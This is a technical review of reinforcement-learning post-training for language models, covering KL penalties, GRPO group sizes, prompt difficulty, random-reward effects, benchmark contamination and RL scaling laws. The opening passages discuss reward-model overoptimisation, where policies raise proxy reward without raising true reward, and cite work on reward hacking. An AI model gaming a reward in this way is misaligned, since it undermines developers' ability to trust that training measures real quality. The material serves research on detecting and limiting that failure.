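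*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty therefore acted much like early stopping, limiting how far the model moved along the same curve of gold reward against divergence. The paper cautions that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but reached their peak gold reward at about the same divergence.

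Later work extended the law and qualified the result about penalties. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β on a billion-parameter model and again found that a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference but reduces exploration. The paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward than any β tested.

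Resets of the reference also gave a higher gold reward than any fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried on one model. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold model to compare the results with reference summaries. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
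| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

To test whether resets only weaken the penalty, the researchers kept the original reference for the smaller Pythia model and lowered β to β/i in the i-th round, which gives each round the same theoretical optimum as resetting. This schedule beat a constant β but not the resets. In a related comparison, runs with and without resets reached similar proxy scores after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The training path can therefore change true quality even when the theoretical optimum and the proxy score are the same.

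Their explanation is that long training within each round leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward and the reward model makes fewer errors. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell, and the reward model's error fell with it. But on a general instruction-following task, an ordinary penalty did better than resets, slightly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Directly penalising large gradients did better than either method.

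The case for a KL penalty is strongest when another language model judges the answers. On GSM8K with such a judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with β = 0.05. The same coefficient had slightly lowered accuracy with the rule-based reward. How much optimisation is safe also depends on the preference data used to train a reward model. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not derive a law for its effect, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) attempts to do.

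## Rollouts per prompt and the difficulty of training prompts

In GRPO, the reward affects an update only when the rollouts for a prompt get different scores, whereas KL penalties and entropy bonuses act on every rollout. How often the scores differ depends on the group size n and on how hard the prompt is for the model. Changing either one can shift the learning curve substantially, even with the same algorithm.

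### The chance that a group gives a signal

If the model solves a prompt with probability p and the n rollouts are independent, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate p | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 96% | 100% |

A prompt's difficulty depends on the model. A mathematics problem with a pass rate of 0.3 for one model and 0.01 for another gives the first model a training signal from nearly every group of eight rollouts, and the second from about one group in 13. Difficulty also changes during training, as prompts move from the top of this table towards the bottom.

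Larger groups don't produce more successes per rollout. At p = 0.01, 512 rollouts contain about five successes on average, however they are grouped. Splitting them into 64 groups of 8 gives an average of 4.9 groups with a signal, compared with 3.8 for eight groups of 64 and about one for a single group of 512. Large groups are worthwhile only if comparing many answers to one prompt teaches the model more than comparing a few answers to each of many prompts.

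The original GRPO has one reason to prefer them, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average gradient from a prompt is then proportional to the expected standard deviation of its group's rewards, which small groups underestimate. The share of the large-group gradient that a prompt receives is

$$\varphi(p,n)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)}\right]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

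where k is the number of successes in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69 rollouts to reach 95% of its large-group gradient, about six times as many as a prompt with even odds. With 8 rollouts it gets 54%.

By the same formula, a prompt with p = 0.01 gets 26% at n = 8 and 67% at n = 64, while a prompt with p = 0.5 gets 93% at n = 8. Small groups therefore bias GRPO towards prompts the model already solves fairly often. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share is 1 − 1/n at every pass rate, so small groups don't cause this bias.

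### How the best group size changes with the budget

The *IsoCompute Playbook* measures how to divide a fixed number of rollouts C between m prompts per update, n rollouts per prompt and K updates:

$$C=m\,n\,K$$

The study used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with further tests on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. To sort mathematics problems by difficulty, the researchers first had the Qwen2.5 model answer each one 16 times. The easy set contained 6,000 problems with pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6, and the hard set contained 5,000 that the model solved at most once. Each set had 300 more problems for validation. The runs used 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set.

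With 32 prompts per update, the best n rose with the budget on both sets and then levelled off. Small groups improved quickly and then plateaued, while larger groups started slowly and kept improving. The logarithm of the best n followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of C. According to the web version of the *IsoCompute Playbook*, the best n levelled off at 512 on the easy set and 128 on the hard set. Groups of 2,048 never beat groups of 512 on the easy set. Measuring compute in tokens instead of rollouts gave almost the same curve.

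Group size (n) had a larger effect than the number of prompts, especially on the easy set, where varying n changed the validation reward by 9.2% and varying the number of prompts changed it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the changes were 3.1% and 2.2%. The researchers recommend choosing n based on the budget, using the fewest prompts that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

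The values of 512 and 128 don't carry over to other models. On easy problems, the best n was 64 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Llama. Validation scores for both stopped rising or fell at n = 128 while the training reward kept rising, which suggests overfitting. The best n also depends on the number of prompts. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best n levelled off at 256, and n = 512 made validation scores worse.

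### Different gains on easy and hard prompts

To find out what larger groups improve, the researchers measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of four (coverage) and the share with all four correct (reliability). Reliability needed larger groups than coverage did on the easy set, but smaller ones on the hard set, because large groups there mainly helped the model find rare solutions.

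On problems that the base model had failed 128 times, increasing the number of rollouts per prompt (n) kept improving coverage, but reliability was highest at n = 64 and lower at n = 256. The best n for the average pass rate is a compromise between coverage and reliability.

Harder prompts favour smaller groups. The *IsoCompute Playbook* attributes this to the many hard prompts that stay unsolved at any n the compute budget allows. Large groups use rollouts on these prompts, while smaller groups leave more updates for the prompts that already give a signal. The probabilities above support this explanation, since at a pass rate of 0.001 even 512 rollouts usually contain no success.

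For the easy set, the researchers start from a theory of training on one prompt. It bounds the error remaining after K updates, each with n rollouts, by the sum of two terms, one shrinking as 1/(nK) and the other as 1/K. More rollouts reduce only the first term, so a fixed budget should go to more updates. Training on many prompts, however, favoured more rollouts per prompt. The researchers attribute this to interference, where an update that helps with one prompt can undo progress on another.

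Sixteen passes through the easy set with n = 8 rollouts per prompt take the same number of rollouts as one pass with n = 128. After the 16 passes with n = 8, pass rates had moved towards the extremes, and some problems that the model had solved at least 30% of the time ended near zero. Progress was more even after the single pass with n = 128.

Dividing by the standard deviation may add to this. In small groups, a prompt that falls behind for any reason gets a smaller share of its gradient, so it is more likely to stay behind.

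A further experiment tested whether large groups help because they give a more accurate average reward to compare each rollout against. With 128 prompts per update, the researchers generated 256 rollouts per prompt to calculate advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. The paper reports that this did about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than full groups of 256, while the web version describes the same comparison as a small gain over groups of 64. Both conclude that the main benefit comes from broader exploration. But each update with full groups also averaged over four times as many rollouts, so less noise in the gradient could also explain the result.

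### What else changes with the group size

In the runs with 32 prompts per update, raising n from 8 to 512 also raised the total batch from 256 to 16,384 rollouts and, under the square-root rule, increased the learning rate eightfold. Small groups could therefore have plateaued lower because their total batches were smaller.

The researchers partly separated the effect of rollouts per prompt (n) from that of total batch size by fixing the total batch. On the easy set, with 8,192 rollouts per update, the best n still rose with the number of updates, so n seems to matter independently of batch size. On the hard set, the best n rose and fell irregularly.

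Small groups may also plateau because the model has seen the same problems too often, in which case fresh prompts would raise the plateau. Three million rollouts cover the easy set once at n = 512 but 64 times at n = 8. Consistent with this explanation, smaller groups gave higher rewards on the training problems for the same compute, even where they did worse in validation. The researchers advise putting more prompts in each batch when a run can't make several passes over the data.

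Larger n was also generally better at high compute with PPO and CISPO, though there was little retuning. With PPO, larger n was better throughout on hard prompts. The differences between large values of n were small on easy prompts.

### Fitting the frontier

The curve for the best n is based on a subset of the validation scores. The researchers sort the scores into narrow bins, for example 0.005 wide, and keep a score only if it enters a higher bin than every score reached with less compute. They call these record-breaking points. They then fit a curve to the values of n at those points, with the constraint that it can only rise.

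They argue that the other scores can be dropped because a run that used less compute had already matched or beaten each of them, so none can be the best result for its compute budget. They report that fitting all the scores gave the same curve with more noise.

Noise in the scores weakens this argument, which would otherwise be sound. Each score comes from four answers to each of 300 problems, so its standard error is up to 1.4 percentage points, or nearly three bins. If a model's true pass rate stayed constant over ten tests, the best of the ten scores would be up to about two points too high on average. The frontier is therefore probably too optimistic, and settings with more tests have more chances of reaching a record score by luck.

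If the tests came after a fixed number of updates, small groups were tested more often per rollout and so had more chances of a lucky high score. That would delay the switch to large groups rather than cause it, so this bias is unlikely to explain the main trend. It matters more on the hard set, where the effect of n was only about 3%.

Two other features of the method could mislead. The fitted curve can't fall, so it can't show a budget at which smaller groups become better again. The frontier also keeps the best checkpoint from a run that later gets worse, so a team relying on it would need to test often and stop in time.

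### Why another study found almost no effect

Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch at 768 rollouts and varied the number per prompt. The last column gives the compute at which each fitted curve reaches a pass rate of 0.55, assuming a starting pass rate of 0.35.

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts per update | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint, GPU-hours | GPU-hours to reach 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
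| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 | 5,200 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 4,800 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 | 6,300 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 | 6,000 |

Neither the ceiling nor the speed changes steadily with n. The ceilings for 8 and 16 rollouts differ by slightly more than the 0.02 margin, but the ceilings for 24 and 32 are lower again, so chance is a likely explanation. Khatri and colleagues call the split a second-order choice at moderate batch sizes and say clearer differences may appear with batches of 2,000 or more.

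This is compatible with the IsoCompute results, partly because the two studies held different things constant. *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) points out that no comparison of group sizes is fair in every respect. If the number of prompts per update is fixed, the total batch grows with n, but if the total batch is fixed, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. Most of the IsoCompute evidence for large groups comes from comparisons with a fixed number of prompts, while all of Khatri's evidence comes from comparisons with a fixed total batch.

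The range of group sizes differs even more. Khatri and colleagues varied n by a factor of four, while the IsoCompute runs varied it by a factor of up to 256. A batch of 768 is too small to test n = 512, since it would hold only one full group.

There was also less reason to expect an effect in their setup. The model's average pass rate on similar problems was above 0.5 for much of the run, so eight rollouts would have been enough to get a signal from many of the prompts. Their recipe divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids the bias against hard prompts in small groups. They also had almost nine times as many problems as the easy set, so problems repeated less often at any given number of rollouts.

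Other experiments also find small effects over a narrow range. Wei and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between GRPO's gradient and the true gradient at fixed batch sizes. In mathematics, groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best similarity at every batch size. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fixed the number of updates at 8,000 and raised n from 4 to 16 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The pass rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 1.9 points. The second gain resembles the coverage gain on the IsoCompute hard set, but the experiment used only one random seed, and the larger groups trained on four times as many rollouts.

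It is less settled whether the best n should grow with the budget at all. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a best group size that depends on the data and the model but not on the budget. In its tests, the best n was mostly 64 but rose to 128 with larger budgets. The derivation considers only the error of the gradient estimate and leaves out exploration and interference, the two effects that the IsoCompute researchers consider most important.

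### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues directly tested the link between successful groups and learning, using models small enough to train hundreds of times. In their text puzzles, a default tool such as a key usually removes an obstacle, but in about 5% of games it never works and the model has to switch to another tool. They wrote all the pretraining games, so they could control how rarely the base model would switch.

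Near the limit of what the models could learn, runs were almost all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules and 53 learned it on all nine. The best predictor of a run's success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch,

$$D=\sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^n\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the base model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem i, and r is the number of times the run presents each problem. The fitted chance that a run learns to switch is

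$$P=1-\exp\left(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\right)$$

This gives about 10% at D = 10, 50% at D = 35 and 90% at D = 80.

The count explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. With 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs learned to switch when the groups had 4 attempts each, but only one out of ten did when they had 256. The groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, and the switch could win in only about 20 of them, so D could not be much above 20. When the researchers presented the same 400 problems eight times, all ten runs learned to switch.

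Too few successful groups can make a skill look impossible to learn. When the switch made up one in 232 of the relevant decisions in pretraining, no run learned it on the original budget, and training made it even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the number of successful groups predicted learning better than the number of attempts or distinct problems under each of twelve changes to their training recipe. For each change, they repeated seven of these tests with ten runs each, for a total of 70 runs per setting. The changes covered the learning rate, the optimiser, gradient clipping, a KL penalty with β = 1, division by the group's standard deviation, and model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters.

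The number of groups needed depended on the recipe. Lower learning rates and plain gradient descent raised it by a factor of two to three. The KL penalty and dividing by the standard deviation each raised it by a factor of about 1.5. The abstract lists model size among the changes that move the threshold, but the detailed comparison showed no detectable effect of size.

One curve, shifted separately for each change, fitted all 910 runs. When the researchers left out a setting and predicted it from the others, the prediction worked if the setting lay between the other tested values, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes outside that range. So the count seems to be the right thing to measure across these recipes, but someone with a new recipe would still have to find its threshold by experiment.

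It is also uncertain how far the result extends to large language models. The puzzles involve one rare skill that transfers to every rule at once, which probably makes learning more abrupt than in mathematics. The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B on the game, but the model didn't play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning.

The preference for small groups here is consistent with the IsoCompute results, where small groups also did better at low compute. Small groups give more chances of a first success from a limited budget. Once successes are common, other limits, such as uneven progress between prompts, matter more.

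### When new prompts look like a new method

Many proposed methods change the training prompts along with the algorithm. For example, if a training set has equal numbers of prompts with pass rates of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.95, 45% of groups give a signal with eight rollouts per prompt. If a team introduces a new loss function and also keeps only the prompts with a pass rate of 0.3, 94% of groups give a signal. The same number of rollouts then produces about twice as many useful groups, even if the new loss does nothing. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the same filter would increase the number of useful groups by only 23%, so the apparent benefit of the loss would depend on the group size.

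A filter can also speed up learning but lower the performance ceiling. The prompts at 0.01 give little signal at first, but they may become learnable after the model trains on the others. If the team removes them permanently, the model misses any later gain from them, and a short run would show only the faster start. Filters that remove easy prompts during training are less risky in this way.

The IsoCompute experiments with mixed training sets show how much the choice of prompts can matter even when the algorithm stays the same. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems, grouped into new difficulty classes based on 128 attempts per problem. Training only on problems that the model had always failed made it much worse at easy ones. Replacing half of them with easy problems largely prevented this but lowered the score on hard problems by about 2%. When very easy problems (pass rates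 of 0.6 to 0.9) then replaced half of the easy ones, scores fell on both the easy and the hard tests. Which mixture looks best therefore depends on the test problems. If the test problems come from the same collection as the training prompts, changing the prompt set also changes the test, so the fitted ceilings before and after the change measure performance on different problems.

Some methods choose prompts as part of the algorithm, which makes the effects harder to separate. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) use some of the rollouts to estimate which prompts give varied rewards, and the rest on those prompts. Choosing prompts this way is an improvement if it saves compute overall, counting the rollouts used to choose them. Kim and colleagues plot accuracy against all rollouts generated so far, which is fairer than plotting it against updates because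 the methods they compare generate different numbers of rollouts per update.

A fair test of a new loss would compare it with the old loss on both the old and new prompt sets, using the same group size and test problems. Recording the share of groups with mixed rewards would help explain any difference. If the curves for the old and new recipes coincide when plotted against the number of mixed groups, the gain probably came from the prompts.

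## The base model as a confound

Two teams can use the same prompts, loss and group size and still reach opposite conclusions if they start from different models. In an extreme example from *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on mathematics problems but gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

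Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, although OLMo2-7B clearly improved with correct rewards. A team that tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could therefore see a 20-point gain even if the reward contained no information.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the updates cancel. Researchers disagree about why some models improve anyway.

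### Existing habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

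Making the model start its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. A training method that happens to encourage code would therefore appear to help the first model and hurt the other two.

The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes the growth of such habits to clipping. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 when the model generates it, and ε is 0.2. Clipping's upper limit is then 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an update that makes the token more likely. But it does stop updates that would lower the probability further once it falls below 0.72. Random updates therefore raise the probability of high-probability tokens on average, which strengthens whatever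 the model already tends to do.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They trained the same model with random rewards and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Shao and colleagues had also tried removing clipping, and their runs improved or declined depending on the random seed.

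Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems. Random rewards push the model in a new direction each time, so K pushes add up to only about √K times a single one, whereas a steady bias adds up to K times its size. A bias one seventeenth as large as each push would equal their sum after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. The true ratio may be much higher than 17, but the runs without clipping are still better evidence against this explanation.

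Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If c of n answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of

$$\frac{c\,(n-c)}{n}$$

With n = 16, this loss is 3 when 12 answers are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so the formula does not by itself favour strong models. The average loss also equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given. The formula can explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

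The experiments also show gains outside the Qwen-Math models. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

### Memorised test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word. These are the percentages:

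| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

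The gains from random rewards follow a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but all their rewards except the correct one changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. The test has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not mathematical ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

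The arithmetic test doesn't fully separate memory from ability. The model's accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps grew, so random rewards may have failed because the longer problems were too hard for it.

Some of the gain also comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, sharply lowered the base model's MATH-500 score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which needs no training. On a fitted sigmoid, a starting score that is too low inflates the total gain but leaves the ceiling A unchanged.

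### Match between model and task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that a model could already do but had not memorised. They measured ability by how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of the KOR-Bench reasoning test, met both conditions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives scores in per cent before training, after training with random rewards and after training with correct ones.

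| Task | Qwen, start | Random | Correct | Llama, start | Random | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 23.6 | 34.4 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so a gain doesn't require memorised test problems. Random rewards lowered both models' scores on Logic, which they rarely solved. Llama's results also show the effect isn't specific to Qwen.

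The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic, a set of puzzles it almost never solved, from 1.5% to 10.2%. Part of the improvement on Operation may also come from better answer formatting, since rewarding Qwen only for the right format raised its score by 10 points. Correct rewards produced higher scores on every task in the table, with a gap of almost 50 points for Qwen on Counterfactual.

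### Evidence from 2026

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, training data and much else, which confounds comparisons between them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using checkpoints saved during the training of a single model, OLMo-2 7B. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated school arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards.

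After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. OLMo-2 then went through mid-training, a further stage of training on curated, task-focused data. Only 5 billion tokens into that stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

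The starting score predicted these gains poorly. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Matching base models by initial accuracy would have made the two look equivalent.

Mao and colleagues also trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training one on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. On answers from the pretraining checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training one gained 4.5. On answers from the mid-training checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Better answers helped both checkpoints, but the later one learned more from the same answers. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this, because it depends only on how many of the answers are correct.

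Another test replaced the problems with random tokens. With a mathematics instruction around the tokens, the best of 32 runs raised the score of a later mid-training checkpoint from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction alone seems to bring out behaviour that random updates can sometimes strengthen.

The gains from random rewards are erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for OLMo2-7B. A team that tested a single checkpoint could have concluded either that random rewards help this model family or that they don't.

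The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can help when the prompts cover a narrow domain in which the model already tends to answer correctly. With broad prompts, random rewards made the output more random and damaged the model's abilities. The narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones 10,000, so the sets differed in size as well as breadth.

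*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination of MATH-500 is well established for Qwen2.5 and makes the model's gains on that benchmark hard to interpret. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, given the results on Operation and on newly generated arithmetic. It remains unclear how updates that should cancel on average produce gains in some runs, and how much clipping contributes.

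### How pretraining changes the curve

With correct rewards, the effect of the base model is more regular. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues combined pretraining runs of different lengths with reinforcement learning, for models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. They fitted

$$R(C)=f(L_{\mathrm{pt}})+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where R is the pass rate after reinforcement-learning compute C, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. $L_{\mathrm{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss on human games that the model has not seen. The function f gives the pass rate at a reference compute $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of 10²⁰ operations, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

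Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher pass rates after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. The slope g rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and depended less on model size.

The ceiling also depends on pretraining, at least in the ten runs with 20-million-parameter models. Only these runs came close enough to a plateau to estimate a ceiling. All ten used the same recipe, but their fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and varied with pretraining loss. The ceiling from any one run would therefore be weak evidence of what the recipe can achieve with a better base model.

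A sigmoid's slope depends on both the total gain and B, so the larger g of longer-pretrained models could come from higher ceilings instead of faster learning. The straight-line fits don't separate these two explanations.

The best use of a compute budget also depends on how far pretraining has gone. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With little pretraining, extra reinforcement learning didn't make up for the weaker starting point. The best split depends on the score used, too. For the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate but barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. Further pretraining improved that share more.

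Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using checkpoints of a billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster. But within each experiment, all the models learned from the same kind of data, so their losses are comparable. Qwen and Llama use different training data and tokenizers, so this law can't predict which will respond better to a recipe.

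### A law for model size

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues fitted a law across model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and then instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Their test loss L is the share of problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with N parameters and training compute C,

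$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N) determines how quickly the failure rate falls. As N grows, k approaches a limit of $K_{\max}$, reaching half of it at $N_0$ parameters. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, $K_{\max}$ is 0.128 and $N_0$ is 17.3 billion. For Llama the values are 0.089 and 11.3 billion. Those values imply:

| Model | k | Fall in failure rate with ten times the compute |
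|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.037 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.083 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.103 | 21% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.037 | 8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.077 | 16% |

The same formula fits both the Qwen and Llama families well, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the optimisation process governs scaling and properties of the base model do not. However, the formula's constants differ between the families. Llama's limit is 30% lower than Qwen's, and after training, the largest Llama model solved about 45% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the largest Qwen model.

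The limit is uncertain. When the researchers fitted the instruction-tuned Qwen models only up to 32 billion parameters, $K_{\max}$ was 0.144 and $N_0$ was 28.3 billion. Both fits give k = 0.103 for the 72-billion-parameter model, but that is 72% of the limit in this fit and 81% in the other. Much larger models would be needed to show where k levels off.

Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 512 and a KL coefficient of 0.001 for every model, so they measured k(N) without retuning at each size. Tuning could raise k for the largest models if they needed a lower learning rate, which would weaken the apparent saturation. It could also raise k for the smallest models if they could tolerate a higher rate, which would make the advantage of size look smaller. Repeating the learning-rate sweep at 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters would show how much of the curve comes from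 size.

The training problems also suited some model sizes better than others. The researchers sorted them from easy to hard by the pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On problems that were moderately hard for that model, the smallest model would often have had no successes to learn from. The problems got harder during each run, so difficulty rose with compute.

This law has no ceiling below a pass rate of 1, so it can't show whether larger models level off at higher pass rates. An alternative formula in the paper's appendix adds a floor to the failure rate and estimates how much training can reduce that rate. For base Qwen models, the estimated reduction rises from 0.07 at 3 billion parameters to 0.33 at 32 billion, then dips to 0.31 at 72 billion. These estimates use only the first 30% of each run, which is a weak basis for estimating a ceiling.

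### Controls for a new method

A study of a new reward or loss should include at least two model families, preferably including one with public training data. OLMo is useful for this because researchers can search its data for test problems and repeat the experiment on earlier checkpoints.

The test should be newer than every model in the comparison. Competition sets such as AIME 2025 have only 30 problems, so the evaluation may also need a fresh set of generated problems. Those problems should be hard enough to leave room for improvement but not so hard that the starting model almost always fails, because a lack of gains would then be difficult to interpret. The starting score should come from the best simple prompt, with and without the chat template.

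A random-reward run with the same prompts and number of steps shows how much a model improves without any information about correctness. On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 74% of the gain from correct ones, so a new reward that adds 24 points there has done little better than random rewards. One such run is not enough. At the early mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2, four of eight random-reward runs climbed from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little to the average gain. At that rate, a single baseline run would fail to show the effect about half the time, and three runs would all fail to show it about one time in eight.

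## Classical deep reinforcement learning: rules for value-based methods

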